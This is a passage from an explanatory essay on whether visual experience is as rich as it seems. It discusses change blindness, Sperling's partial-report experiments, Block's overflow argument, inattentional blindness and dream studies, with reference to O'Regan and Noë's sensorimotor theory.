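Cohen's answers in the second row are the most open to dispute. Like Simons and Rensink, he argues that people may represent things they fail to report. He draws a parallel with one of Noam Chomsky's theories, in which a passive sentence such as "the cake was eaten" contains a silent marker after the verb, where "the cake" started out. Speakers cannot report the marker, but linguists do not take that as evidence against it. Cohen also notes that people look longer at changed objects, though this does not show that they represent the whole scene in detail. He does not think that representations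 are like photographs.

People also have good reason to believe that they notice large things in plain view. Cohen points out that outside the laboratory they usually do, and that when they miss something they generally never find out, so their experience keeps confirming the belief. He finds the same confidence in courtrooms, where juries give great weight to eyewitnesses. In his view, change blindness shows a limit on an ability that people thought was reliable, much as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows a limit on their ability to compare lengths.

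None of the beliefs in the table is about experience itself. A person might have no opinion about her brain but still think she is seeing every face in a crowd clearly. She would be wrong in just the way the grand illusion hypothesis says, and Cohen's argument that ordinary people lack theories of representation would not apply to her. His explanation of the surprise does not require this further mistake, but it does not rule it out.

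*Change blindness blindness*, a paper from 2007, provides limited evidence about why people are overconfident in their ability to notice changes. Participants missed more changes when they were not looking for them, particularly in complex scenes, yet they predicted that they would do equally well either way. They may have thought that everything in view registers without effort, which would be close to a belief about experience. But they may just have been generalising from ordinary life, where visual transients normally alert people to changes whether or not they are looking for them.

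People also remain overconfident about noticing a change when a long delay separates the view before it from the view after it. To notice the change, they need to remember the earlier view, however rich their experience of it was. At least some of their overconfidence is therefore about memory and noticing. *Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* allows that people may both overestimate their skills and have false beliefs about mental representations.

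Surprise at something other than a missed change would be better evidence of what people believe about their experience. Clark describes a demonstration by Dennett in which someone keeps her eyes on Dennett's nose while he slowly brings in a playing card from the side. People tend to be surprised by how close the card must come to the centre of gaze before they can tell its colour, since colour sensitivity is good only near the centre. The viewer does not have to remember or compare anything, so overconfidence about noticing changes cannot explain her surprise. Her surprise suggests that she took herself to be seeing more colour than she was. But she is also used to finding out a card's colour by glancing at it, which she is not allowed to do here. Noe and O'Regan can therefore say that she was surprised by how much she normally relies on moving her eyes.

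### Clark's objection to the skill theory

Clark accepts that vision seems rich because people have access to detail, and that they are under no grand illusion. He disagrees with O'Regan and Noë about which skills matter. On their account, a person's experience depends on her mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, including those that come from the build of her eyes and body.

Suppose one woman's eyes make slightly faster saccades than another's, so the input from their eyes changes with movement in slightly different ways. Clark argues that O'Regan and Noë must either say that the two women have slightly different visual experiences or explain which physical differences matter and why. He reports that they chose the first option, holding that physical differences necessarily bring differences in the quality of experience. Clark thinks this should be an open empirical question, and he calls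 tying experience so closely to the details of the body "sensorimotor chauvinism".

He thinks experience depends on broader knowledge. Someone who sees a cup knows that she could pick it up to drink from it or throw it at the wall, and she knows what would follow. She doesn't need to know, even implicitly, exactly how its image would slide across her retina, as long as some other part of her visual system can handle the movement.

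In support, Clark cites a patient known as DF, who has damage to the visual pathway for recognising objects. She says she has no conscious experience of the shape and orientation of objects, but she can turn a letter the right way to post it through a slot. She does badly if she has to wait until the slot is out of sight. Her brain can apparently use fine visual detail to control her hand without her experiencing it.

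O'Regan and Noë also require a person to use her sensorimotor mastery for thought and planning, and DF apparently cannot use the slot's orientation in that way, so she is not a straightforward counterexample to their view. Her case still challenges it somewhat, because if the low-level details can guide action outside experience, O'Regan and Noë need a reason to think that every such detail affects what experience is like.

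### Is access to detail the same as experience of it?

Clark compares the richness of a scene to that of a web page full of links. A visitor knows she can reach a great deal of information with a click. He also compares it to the feeling of knowing a lot about pulp detective novels, which does not require having all the plots in mind at once.

A visitor to a web page can open the pages behind its links, but she does not seem to see them. Access alone therefore cannot explain why a bookcase at the edge of her view seems visually present. O'Regan and Noë can appeal to low-level differences: the input from the bookcase changes when she blinks, and a sudden movement there would draw her attention. Clark wants to tie experience less closely to such details, so he has less to say about why the bookcase and the linked pages seem so different.

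Even if access explains why things seem present, it may not amount to experiencing their details. Suppose a viewer faces a wall of two hundred tiles, each painted with a different bird. She sees that birds cover the wall and knows that she can inspect any of them, but she has not yet looked at the tile that shows a heron. On Noë's view, the heron's details are present to her as something she can look at. A supporter of the illusion view could accept this and add that she is wrong if she thinks she is already experiencing the shape of the heron's beak. Noë would probably agree, but deny that people think this. The two views differ mainly in how they describe the way things seem.

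Others think that the viewer experiences more than either side allows. *Experience, attention, and mental representation* (2001), a commentary on O'Regan and Noë, argues that they are unpersuasive in claiming that we see only what we attend to. It also argues that they should reject only crude ideas of pictures in the brain, not internal representation in general. If the viewer experiences the heron before attending to it, her access to it only partly explains why the scene seems rich to her.

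Dokic (2023), in *The Feelings of Presence, Reality, and Virtuality*, writes that the feeling of presence pervades ordinary experience but does not always accompany what otherwise seem to be genuine perceptual experiences. His notion of presence may differ slightly from Noë's. Still, if someone can see something without feeling that it is present, explaining that feeling does not by itself explain seeing.

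One way to test the connection is to limit people's access and see how their vision changes. O'Regan and Noë describe an experiment in which people learned to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that resembled Chinese characters. They could look at the middle of a symbol for as long as they liked, but it vanished as soon as their eyes moved. They found this very irritating and needed hundreds of trials to learn the symbols. Even then, they often failed to recognise a symbol that appeared as little as half a degree from its usual position.

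These people clearly had trouble learning and recognising the symbols without eye movements, as O'Regan and Noë would expect. But the experiment did not measure how detailed each symbol looked while it was on the screen. A person could see every stroke of an unfamiliar character and still fail to recognise it the next time.

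## Do people experience more than they can report?

People who glimpse a card of letters for a twentieth of a second often insist that they saw more letters than they can name. If they are right, people can experience more than they can report, and vision may be as rich as it seems. George Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, cites examples of this complaint going back to 1883. Asking people what they saw does not settle whether they are right, because they would have to name letters they have already forgotten.

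### Sperling's letters

Sperling first measured how many symbols people could report after a brief look. Five trained observers saw cards of letters, some with digits mixed in, for 50 milliseconds each and wrote down as many symbols as they could. On the fuller cards they got about 4.3 right on average, with individual averages from 3.8 to 5.2. The arrangement of the letters made little difference, and neither did the exposure time, which Sperling varied from 15 to 500 milliseconds. The observers were therefore not simply short of time to look.

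Sperling then borrowed an idea from school exams, where an examiner can estimate how much a student knows from a few questions, as long as the student doesn't know them in advance. After the card had vanished, he played a tone to indicate which row the observer should write down. A row had at most four symbols, so the observer could remember all of it.

Suppose an observer sees a card with three rows of four letters. After the card is gone, a tone picks one row, and she gets three of its letters right. She could not have known which row the tone would pick, so she must have had about three letters available from every row, or 3/4 × 12 = 9 letters. Asked to report the whole card, she would have managed about four. *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 paper, describes roughly this result: people can report as many letters from one row, chosen after the display has gone,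 as from the whole display.

According to Hanover College, which offers a classroom version of the experiment, the number of available letters falls to the ordinary limit when the tone comes about half a second late. The large, short-lived store that holds the letters until then is called iconic memory.

Partial report measures how much information about the letters outlasts the card. It does not directly measure how the letters looked.

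### A cue between two displays

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003) later combined Sperling's cue with a test of change detection in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*. They showed people an array of rectangles, a grey screen for 1.6 seconds, and then the array again, and asked whether a rectangle had changed orientation. People did better if a cue marked the place where a change might occur. The cue helped whenever it appeared during the grey interval, but not once the second array had appeared.

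Landman and his coauthors concluded that people start with a large representation, which the second array overwrites. Attending to one rectangle did not seem to destroy the representation of the others, since people performed as well when a wrong cue was followed by a correct one as when they saw a single correct cue.

To say how large such a representation is, researchers need to turn right and wrong answers into a number of items. Suppose a viewer remembers k of the N items in a display, and any one of them may change. The chance that she remembers the one that changes is k/N, and in that case she notices. Otherwise she guesses, and says "changed" as often as she does when nothing has changed. If H is again the proportion of changes she reports (hits) and F her rate of false alarms, then

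H = k/N + (1 − k/N)F,

which rearranges to

k = N(H − F)/(1 − F).

With N = 8, H = 0.6 and F = 0.2, this gives k = 8 × 0.4/0.8 = 4 items. A viewer who remembers four of the eight items notices half the changes and guesses correctly on a fifth of the rest, which gives H = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, as expected.

This formula fits tests in which the whole display returns and the viewer does not know which item to check. If the experimenter marks one item, the viewer only has to remember that one. If she does, she can also tell when it has not changed, so she makes fewer false alarms. These tests need the simpler formula from the copying experiments, k = N(H − F), which gives 3.2 items instead of four for the same scores. Researchers have often used the two formulas interchangeably. Both assume that a person either remembers an item well enough to compare it or knows nothing about it.

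Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?*, marked one item and used the formula that fits. Ten people saw between 4 and 32 rectangles for a quarter of a second, and later judged whether the marked one had changed orientation. The marker appeared at one of three times:

| When the marker appeared | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds after the first array vanished | Nearly all the items, even with 32 (white rectangles on black) |
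| 1 second after it vanished, before the second array | More than ten items beyond the usual four |
| 100 milliseconds after the second array appeared | About four items |

Sligte and colleagues attribute the middle result to a "fragile" form of visual short-term memory. It holds at least twice as much as ordinary visual working memory and lasts at least four seconds, but new patterns overwrite it. When a display of randomly oriented rectangles appeared in the same places before the marker, the marker gave no benefit. A plain flash of light did not remove the benefit.

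People can make many errors and still produce a large estimate. With 32 rectangles, an estimate of 14 items requires H − F to be only about 0.44, for example 72 per cent hits and 28 per cent false alarms. The formula extrapolates from one rectangle to the whole array, much as Sperling extrapolated from one row.

One objection is that people might have remembered groups of rectangles as single shapes. To discourage this, the researchers rotated every unmarked rectangle 90 degrees between the arrays. The rotation could itself have hurt performance when the marker came late, and a further experiment suggested that it accounted for about 20 per cent of the earlier marker's advantage. Capacity also roughly doubled in tests with letters, digits and astrological symbols, which are hard to group.

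It is less clear that fragile memory is a separate store. *The development of retro-cue benefits with extensive practice* notes that most researchers think such cues work within ordinary working memory. For instance, a cue might protect a weakly held item from the second array. Sligte's participants had also practised for three hours, and practice raised their scores in every condition.

The same experiments cast some doubt on whether iconic memory is a kind of memory. White rectangles on a black background leave a strong afterimage, but red rectangles on an equally bright grey background do not. When the marker came 10 milliseconds after the array, people did markedly worse with the red rectangles than with the white ones, and a brief flash of light eliminated this difference. Sligte and colleagues conclude that iconic memory depends mainly on the retina continuing to respond after the display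 has gone. If so, a person who reads off a row of Sperling's letters may be consulting a fading image in her eye, somewhat as she would consult a scene that was still there.

### Block's argument

The philosopher Ned Block uses such results to argue for overflow, the claim that experience contains more than a person can access at that moment. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it, from access consciousness, which is a matter of cognitive access. Applied to Sperling's experiment, his argument runs roughly as follows:

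1. Viewers say that they saw all the letters.
2. They can name most of the letters in any row that a later cue picks, so detailed information about nearly all the letters was present before the cue.
3. They can hold only about four letters in working memory, which access requires.
4. The best explanation is that they consciously experienced nearly all the letters but could access only a few.

Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, describes Block's position as a claim about the overall balance of evidence rather than a proof, and as a threat to theories that tie consciousness to cognitive access.

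The first step depends on what viewers mean by "all the letters". A viewer might mean that she saw the particular shape of each letter, or only that the card was full of letters and none looked missing. In the second case, her report is true even if she never experienced the difference between a K and an R in the bottom row. She may not be able to say which she meant, because the card is gone by the time she is asked.

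The third step depends on what counts as access. If access means that information is available on request, Sperling's experiment shows no overflow of particular letters, because the viewer could have named any letter if the tone had picked its row. There is overflow only if access means holding the letters in working memory, and even then only if the viewer experienced them. The psychologist Morten Overgaard similarly argues, according to *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion*, that existing data do not demonstrate overflow. He thinks overflow is possible in theory if access means working memory or attention, but very hard to demonstrate.

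A rival explanation of the fourth step is that the brain briefly holds unconscious information about all the letters, and the cue brings some of it into experience. Sligte and colleagues are sympathetic to Block's view, and suggest that fragile memory may reveal perception without immediate access. But they acknowledge that researchers must first show that its contents are perceptual and not unconscious. They cite evidence that fragile memory holds whole objects, with their features joined and separated from the background. This makes its contents more like ordinary perception, though unconscious representations could be organised in the same way.

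### Can a cue change what someone has just seen?

Block assumes that the viewer's experience of the letters is already settled when the tone sounds. The philosopher Ian Phillips disputes this, arguing that the tone may shape the experience after the letters have disappeared. A viewer would then experience the top row in detail because the tone picked that row, and with a different tone she would have experienced the bottom row in detail instead. Sperling's method of adding up the rows across trials would then measure how many letters she could have experienced, not how many she experienced on any one trial.

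Later events can affect how earlier ones look. If a dot flashes in one place and another dot flashes nearby a moment later, people often see a single dot move across the gap. The direction of this apparent motion depends on where the second dot flashes, so the brain can't determine it before then. Sperling's tone could come soon enough after the card to affect how the card looks in a similar way.

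This reply is harder to apply to the experiments with rectangles. A cue that comes a second or more after the array has vanished would have to affect an experience that seems to be long over. Landman's wrong cues are also a problem for the reply, since the wrong cue should already have favoured a different rectangle before the right cue appeared. A sceptic about overflow can more plausibly say here that the information was unconscious until the cue arrived.

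Phillips's reply explains how people could do well with a cue without having experienced every letter, but it does not account for one part of Block's evidence. People who try to report the whole card hear no tone that favours a row, yet they too insist that they saw more than they can name.

### Gist and averages

Michael Cohen (the psychologist who studied flickering pictures), Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher (2016) offer an explanation of that impression. In their view, people have access not only to a few attended objects but also to the gist of a scene and to summary statistics, such as the average size of the apples on a market stall or the range of colours in a flower bed. If they are right, the stall seems full of apples because the shopper has access to information about the whole stall. This explanation does not require her to have an inaccessible experience of each apple.

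People can judge the average of a group, such as the average expression of a crowd, without access to the individual items. According to *Ensemble perception without phenomenal awareness of elements*, when people see things as a group, they also find it harder to tell what any one member is like, particularly in peripheral vision.

But an average is a poor match for how a group looks. *An embarrassment of richnesses* (2024) describes someone who sees several circles of different sizes out of the corner of her eye. If her experience represents only their average size, they should all appear to be that size. They do not seem to, so something else must determine how each circle looks.

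This objection works best against a theory with only a few simple averages. *Demystifying visual awareness* distinguishes averages over a set of objects, such as mean size, from statistics computed over the image itself, regardless of the objects in it. It proposes that the visual system computes many of these image statistics across the whole field of view. A large enough set could preserve much of the difference between a large circle on the left and a small one on the right. But the more detail the statistics preserve, the less they differ from a detailed representation, and the less clear it is that people have access to all of them.

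Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, found that people's explicit reports of summary statistics underestimate how rich their perception of a group is. So a person may register more about the apples than she can report, even as a summary, but Block would still have to show that she experiences the extra information. *The perceptual average in ensemble representation* (2025) questions whether the averages are perceptual, and relates them to the gist that people retain in long-term memory. If the average arises in memory, a correct report of it is weak evidence of how the group looked.

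Some summaries of a scene require attention. In earlier experiments, people doing two tasks at once could judge how varied the colours were in a region they were not focusing on, with no apparent loss of performance. Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, repeated this result near the centre of gaze, but found that people did worse in parts of the periphery to which they paid little attention. Participants' confidence reflected their poorer performance. These results count against the idea that people always have accurate summaries of their whole field of view. They also suggest that people are less deluded about their peripheral vision than the grand illusion hypothesis implies.

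The psychologist Emily Ward argued in 2018 that unaccessed experience, if it exists, would be sparse. Her conclusion would make overflow much less appealing, since Block's argument is meant to show that we really do see as much as we seem to. A viewer could experience more of the bottom row than she accesses, such as a vague sense of dark strokes, without experiencing four distinct letters. Even if she retains enough information to report the letters when cued, that does not show how clear her experience was before the cue.

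### Taking colour away

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested the impression of a colourful world, in an experiment that Beatson and colleagues describe. People wearing virtual-reality headsets explored moving, real-world scenes. The headset tracked their eyes and kept colour only around where they were looking, while the rest gradually turned grey. Participants often failed to notice, and some remained unaware even when less than 5 per cent of the display was in colour.

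A street that is grey except for a small coloured patch is strange in itself, so the people viewing it did not need to remember an earlier picture to find something wrong, as people in the flicker experiments did. Forgetting is therefore a less likely explanation for failing to notice the missing colour than it is for missing a change.

It is still uncertain how the periphery looked to those who noticed nothing. The result fits three possibilities: it looked coloured because the brain supplied what was missing, it looked grey but they did not attend to this, or they had no definite experience of colour there. If the brain supplied the colour, experience was rich but inaccurate. This is not the kind of richness Block needs, because the colour would not have come from the scene. Beatson and colleagues leave open whether the brain fills in the periphery all the time or only when the information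 becomes relevant to what the person is doing.

The experiment shows most clearly that people do not notice colour across their whole field of view while they look around. A person who doesn't report that their surroundings are grey has not said that the surroundings looked coloured.

### Objects that people say they missed

Experiments on inattentional blindness usually rely on one question, such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" People who answer "no" count as not having seen the unexpected object. But some may have seen something and answered "no" because they doubted that it was unusual, worried that they would have to identify it, or feared that a "yes" would suggest they had neglected the task.

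Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, therefore asked further questions in five online experiments with about 25,000 people, each of whom saw at most one unexpected object. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross for 200 milliseconds, at one side of the display. Of the 374 people analysed, 107 (28.6 per cent) said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers told these people about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6 per cent chose correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

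This result could mean that everyone in the group had a little information, or that about 27 per cent knew the answer and the rest guessed. In a larger experiment, the 204 people who said "no" with high confidence still did better than chance as a group, at a level equivalent to about 60 per cent correct. So the effect does not come only from people who hesitated before saying "no". But the result still describes a group, and does not identify any individual who saw the line.

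In the last two experiments, the unexpected object crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges. In the final one, which included 8,069 people in the analysis, the object was orange or green so that its colour would not match the squares. People who denied noticing the object could tell its colour and shape slightly better than chance, but not which side it had been on. The effects were very small, equivalent to about 52 per cent correct for colour and 55 per cent for shape if the person has no leaning towards either answer.

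Nartker and colleagues also showed some people no unexpected object, so that they could separate how well people detect an object from how ready they are to say "yes". They used signal detection theory, which treats a "yes" as a decision that the evidence has passed some threshold. If z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and bias is

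c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means that people lean towards "no". In the final experiment, 71 per cent of people who were shown an object said "yes", compared with about 7.3 per cent (after a standard statistical correction) of those who were not. The z values are 0.55 and −1.45, so d′ is about 2.0 and c is 0.45. People could usually tell whether there had been an object, but as a group they required fairly strong evidence before saying so.

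Willingness to report therefore affects how many people count as inattentionally blind, so such experiments are weaker evidence that people have no experience of what they do not attend to. This supports overflow less than it might seem to, because Block needs experience that goes beyond access. When the researchers asked about the line directly, some people used information about it to answer, so they had access to that information even though the usual question missed it.

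The information might also have been unconscious. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. Nartker and colleagues tentatively interpret deliberate answers about an object's features as evidence of conscious perception unless there is good reason to think otherwise. They favour the idea that inattention degrades awareness without abolishing it. Given scores of 52 and 55 per cent, the remaining awareness may be very faint, at least in the longer task.

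### Describing what is in view

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by letting people describe a picture while they look at it. In *The Honeycomb illusion*, Bertamini, Herzog and Bruno (2016) filled a screen with 1,080 hexagons that all had short lines at their corners. They asked 12 people to keep their eyes on the centre and describe the texture as fully as possible in their own words.

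All 12 participants saw hexagons across the whole screen but saw the short lines only near the centre. On average they reported lines on about eight hexagons, and half of the participants reported them only on the six around the central one. When they looked left or right, they saw the lines there but not elsewhere. By then everyone knew that the lines covered the screen, but nobody could use this knowledge to see them away from where they were looking.

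These observers described how the pattern looked while it was in view, so they did not have to remember it or guess what the experimenter wanted to know about it. Their descriptions are still reports, but they are better evidence about experience than a later answer about a vanished card. They count against the idea that people always take the periphery to be as detailed as the centre. They also count against a simple version of Noë's view that detail seems present because a person knows how to reach it. The observers knew that a glance would reveal the lines anywhere on the screen, but the distant hexagons still looked bare.

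The periphery looked less bare when the researchers made the hexagons red and left the short lines white. Nine of the 12 participants then said that they could see the lines everywhere, which makes it unlikely that they had just been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. How much detail people seem to see away from the centre depends on the pattern, and a single figure for the richness of visual experience would hide this variation.

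## Can visual experience occur with no scene to consult?

The observers of the honeycomb pattern could look again at any hexagon they wondered about. Someone dreaming of a tiled floor has no floor to look at, yet may seem to see one as clearly as if awake. This is a problem for claim (c), that visual experience consists in skillfully exploring a scene and that activity in internal representations does not produce it.

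Dreams, hallucinations and picturing a friend's face with closed eyes are all awkward for the claim that the world serves as its own outside memory. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield also evoked visual memories by stimulating the brain directly. In all these cases, the brain seems able to produce visual experience without a scene to consult.

### The argument from dreams

Antti Revonsuo (2002), in *Dreaming and the place of consciousness in nature*, made the objection in a commentary on O'Regan and Noë's paper. He concentrates on REM sleep, the stage in which the eyes make rapid movements and vivid dreams are common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

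1. In REM sleep, people often have visual experiences of the same form as waking ones. They seem to have a body and to be in the middle of a world.
2. They can hardly interact with their real surroundings at the time, because the brain blocks most input from the senses and almost completely paralyses the muscles.
3. Their brains are about as active as when they are awake.
4. So the immediate causes that are sufficient for these experiences lie inside the brain.
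5. If visual experience consisted in exploring a scene, it could not occur without one.
6. So visual experience does not consist in exploring a scene.

Revonsuo adds that people who have lost their sight still occasionally have fully visual dreams. For some of them, dreaming is the only way to see colours or the face of someone they love.

In *Sins of omission and commission*, O'Brien and Opie also draw a conclusion about waking life from dreams and hallucinations, which they report many theorists take as a sign that the brain uses internal representations to construct even accurate experiences. Brain imaging offers some support for this. In another commentary, the neuroscientists Geraint Rees and Chris Frith cite studies in which hallucinations were accompanied by extra activity in the parts of the visual cortex that specialise in whatever the person was hallucinating. They claim only that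 this activity consistently accompanies the experience and is probably necessary for it, not that it is enough to produce it.

### Pictures in the head

In their paper, O'Regan and Noë anticipate an objection based on dreams. They answer that even if a dream seems like a picture, it does not follow that the brain contains one, just as seeing red does not require red neurons. They make the same argument about mental imagery. Some researchers think that people form mental images by sending signals back to the primary visual cortex, which is laid out like a map of the retina. O'Regan and Noë reply that a computer can display letters on its screen without having little letters in its electronics.

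This is a good answer to anyone who uses dreams to argue for pictures in the brain, but Revonsuo does not argue for them. He agrees that dreams are never experienced as pictures in the head, and none of his premises is about pictures. His conclusion would stand even if the brain produced dreams using a code that looked nothing like a floor.

O'Regan and Noë also doubt that dreams are as picture-like as people say. If waking people can exaggerate how much detail they see, dreamers presumably can too, and they usually describe their dreams only after waking. But even a sketchy dream of a floor is a visual experience with no floor present, so this doubt helps their account only if dreams are hardly visual at all.

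### How steady are dreams?

O'Regan and Noë's more interesting reply is that dreamt detail is unstable. If a dreamer reads a card, looks away and reads it again, the writing will have changed. They suggest that the visual system cannot keep an experienced world stable without the real world to serve as its own model.

They credit this observation to a personal communication from the dream researcher Stephen LaBerge. In *To Sleep Perchance to Read*, LaBerge recalls that in 1985 he recommended rereading to test whether one is dreaming. He had found that the writing changed every time he reread it in a lucid dream, in which the dreamer knows she is dreaming. Lucidity Letter (1987) also called reading the most reliable test. LaBerge acknowledges that the evidence was at first anecdotal. People who try the test may also expect the writing to change, and in a dream that expectation might be enough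 to change it.

Lucid dreamers can provide better evidence because they can carry out instructions while asleep. *Lucid Dreaming* (LaBerge, Levitan and Dement, 1986) reported that 13 people used deliberate eye movements during REM sleep to signal that they knew they were dreaming. *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming* (LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo, 2018) used such signals to investigate whether seeing something in a dream is more like perceiving it or imagining it.

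People's eyes glide along with a slowly moving object when they watch it, but mostly advance in jumps when they only imagine the movement. In the main task, five lucid dreamers followed their own thumb in a dream as it traced a circle, 21 times in all. While awake, they also followed the movement with their eyes open and imagined it with their eyes closed.

People's eyes spent about 22 percentage points more of the time gliding in dreams than in imagination, and about 25 points more in waking perception than in imagination. They also made about 1.4 fewer saccades a second when dreaming than when imagining. A smaller test with side-to-side movement gave similar results. One participant imagined the movement during a lucid dream, and her eyes jumped more than people's eyes did when they followed a thumb they saw in the dream.

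The researchers found no significant difference between dreaming and perceiving, but with so few participants they could have missed one. Participants made about half a saccade more per second when dreaming than when awake. Lucid dreams are also unusual, but the study includes one dream that was not lucid. A participant dreamed that he was practising the task in the laboratory and realised he had been asleep only when he woke. His eyes moved smoothly for 91 per cent of the time and made no saccades.

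Dreamt things can therefore be steady enough for the eyes to follow, which makes it hard to dismiss dreams as faint imagery. But a thumb is a large, familiar object, and the dreamer was moving it herself and watching it the whole time. The result is compatible with the finding that writing in dreams changes while the dreamer looks away. If both findings are right, a dreamt object can stay steady while the dreamer attends to it, but there may be nothing to restore its details when she looks back, as O'Regan and Noë would expect.

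In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues tested one of the laws that O'Regan and Noë consider typical of vision, that the input goes blank when the eyes close. They asked lucid dreamers to open and close their eyes within the dream. The dreamers reported what happened by sniffing in patterns and, in some cases, by twitching facial muscles. Eleven people produced 150 signals during REM sleep.

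When participants closed their dreamt eyes, the view faded only about half the time. One participant, who was exploring what looked like a company building, saw the same view with her dreamt eyes open, closed and open again. Her report also counts against the idea that dreamt scenes always change between one look and the next. The one-half figure is rough because two of the eleven participants produced 102 of the signals.

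Part of this result fits O'Regan and Noë's account. They write that if a person's input from an object did not change in the usual way when she moved her eyes, she would not be seeing it and might be hallucinating. They also predict systematic differences between dreams and waking life. But a dreamer who still has a view after closing her eyes is having a visual experience while one of the laws of vision fails, so the laws do not have to hold at that moment for her to have the experience.

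Konkoly's method also qualifies Revonsuo's second premise. The experimenters reminded some of the sleepers of the task with quiet beeps and sometimes speech, so sleepers are not completely cut off from the world. But a beep carries no information about what an office building looks like, so the brain must have supplied the view.

### Brief flashes

A picture shown only for an instant is gone before the viewer can consult it, because the eyes need about 150 milliseconds to start a saccade. O'Regan and Noë discuss experiments by Mary Potter in which people could pick out a target picture from a series that changed every 125 milliseconds. Simon Thorpe and his colleagues recorded electrical activity from the brain and found that, 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the cortex already had information about whether it contained an animal.

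O'Regan and Noë answer that animals are very familiar, so people may need only a few distinctive features to recognise one. Following the psychologist Ulric Neisser, they doubt that people in such experiments are "seeing" the pictures in the normal sense. They contrast these results with their own experiment, in which people who could not move their eyes took hundreds of trials to learn unfamiliar symbols. In other studies, people had trouble telling apart patterns of random black and white squares without eye movements, and could not count more than four dots in an afterimage, which moves with the eye. O'Regan and Noë compare this to trying to recognise an object lying on your hand when you are not allowed to feel it.

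The shapes in these studies were large enough to make out, so poor acuity away from the centre of gaze does not explain the difficulty, though O'Regan and Noë allow that neighbouring shapes may have interfered with one another somewhat. The experiments are good evidence that eye movements help people learn and count. But people could hardly have learned the symbols at all if they had seen nothing while their eyes were still.

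The experiments with flashes have a similar weakness. Thorpe's recordings show that the brain has information about an animal, but not that the viewer has experienced seeing one yet. Sperling's cards of letters are better evidence of experience, since people who glimpse them often insist that they saw more letters than they can name. A few distinctive features might explain how someone recognises a dog in a flash, but not why she has a visual experience of it.

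In his commentary, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn also points out that people can see a figure that slides behind a narrow slit, although only a sliver of the figure is visible at a time and they have not explored it. He concludes that vision does not require sensorimotor contingencies, though they may often play a part.

### Knowledge without movement

O'Regan and Noë explain both flashes and dreams with the weaker reading of their account, in which knowing what movement would do is enough for visual experience. A person sitting still can hear a sound because her brain has learned how this kind of input changes when she turns her head. Similarly, her brain can treat a flash, or the effect of Penfield's electrode, as the kind of input that would change if she moved her eyes. Dreamers also have this knowledge, so O'Regan and Noë see no reason why dreamers should not have visual experiences.

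This also accounts for the dreams of people who have lost their sight, since they learned the laws of vision when they could see. Someone who had never seen should not have fully visual dreams. But the theory that the brain builds its representations from past experience could make the same prediction, so testing it would not decide between the two theories.

In the main paper, O'Regan and Noë wrote that consciousness "does not in fact arise in the brain". But in their reply, they are "happy to accept" that neural activity during dreaming is sufficient to produce the dreamer's experience. They also grant that the brain must represent the laws of sensorimotor contingency. Together, these concessions allow that a sleeping brain can produce visual experience by using what it represents, which is very close to what the second half of claim (c) denies. They can still deny that the brain needs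 a picture of the scene, but Revonsuo did not claim that it does.

They also compare consciousness with life. A heartbeat is a reliable sign that a person is alive, but it does not generate life, because being alive means being able to breathe, eat, grow and so on. They think it is equally simplistic to say that the brain produces consciousness. This comparison is hard to reconcile with what they say about dreams, because they accept that a dreaming brain's activity is sufficient for the experience, while a beating heart is not sufficient for any of those abilities.

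### Causing an experience and being part of it

A singer can stay in tune by listening to a piano. If the piano stops, she may drift off key, but she is still singing, so the piano was steadying her voice without being part of it. The piano was part of the duet, however, and the duet ended when the piano stopped.

The world might only cause visual experience, or it might also be part of it. Light from a bottle causes a viewer to experience it, and looking again keeps her experience accurate and stable. Almost everyone can accept this, including people who think the experience is entirely in her brain. According to claim (c), the bottle and her exploration of it are also part of the experience. One motive for this claim is the more general thesis that minds extend beyond the skull.

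The dream argument is compatible with the idea that the world causes and stabilises waking experience. If writing in dreams changes from one look to the next, that is evidence that the world stabilises what we see when awake. But this instability cannot show that the world is part of experience, because a dreamer who reads two different words on a card has had two visual experiences with no card there.

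The argument does threaten the idea that the world is part of visual experience. It shows fairly convincingly that a scene is not part of every such experience, so (c) is false as a claim about all of them. It shows less about waking life. A singer may sing her part of a duet exactly the same way without the piano, but the piano is still part of the duet. Likewise, O'Regan and Noë could say that seeing a bottle includes the bottle and that dreaming of one is a different kind of event. Revonsuo would reply that by "experience" he means something like the singer's part, which she can perform alone.

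Elizaveta Solomonova and Xin Wei Sha, who stress the role of activity in perception, claim that perceiving, imagining and dreaming are inseparable. *Dreaming*, a commentary on their article, argues that the evidence does not support a strict reading of this claim, though a looser one may be acceptable. The recordings by LaBerge and colleagues are another reason for caution, since eye movements during imagining differed from those during both dreaming and perceiving.

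Those recordings also make it harder to limit (c) to waking life. If seeing a thumb and dreaming of one are different kinds of event, a defender of (c) has to explain why the eyes follow both in much the same way. The simplest explanation is that the brain does much the same thing in both cases. The defender can accept that and still hold that the real thumb is part of seeing it, but then needs a reason other than how the experience seems to the person having it.

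## Which theories of vision and consciousness depend on a detailed internal model?

A dreamer can apparently see an office building when none is there, which suggests that the brain can produce visual experience on its own. It may not need a detailed internal model to do this, since it might work from a sketch or from expectations about what would come into view next. Theories of vision and consciousness disagree about how much the brain has to contain, so evidence against a detailed model weakens some of them far more than others.

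### How much each theory needs

The theory that the brain joins fixations into one stored picture needs the most detail, and Marr's theory needs somewhat less.

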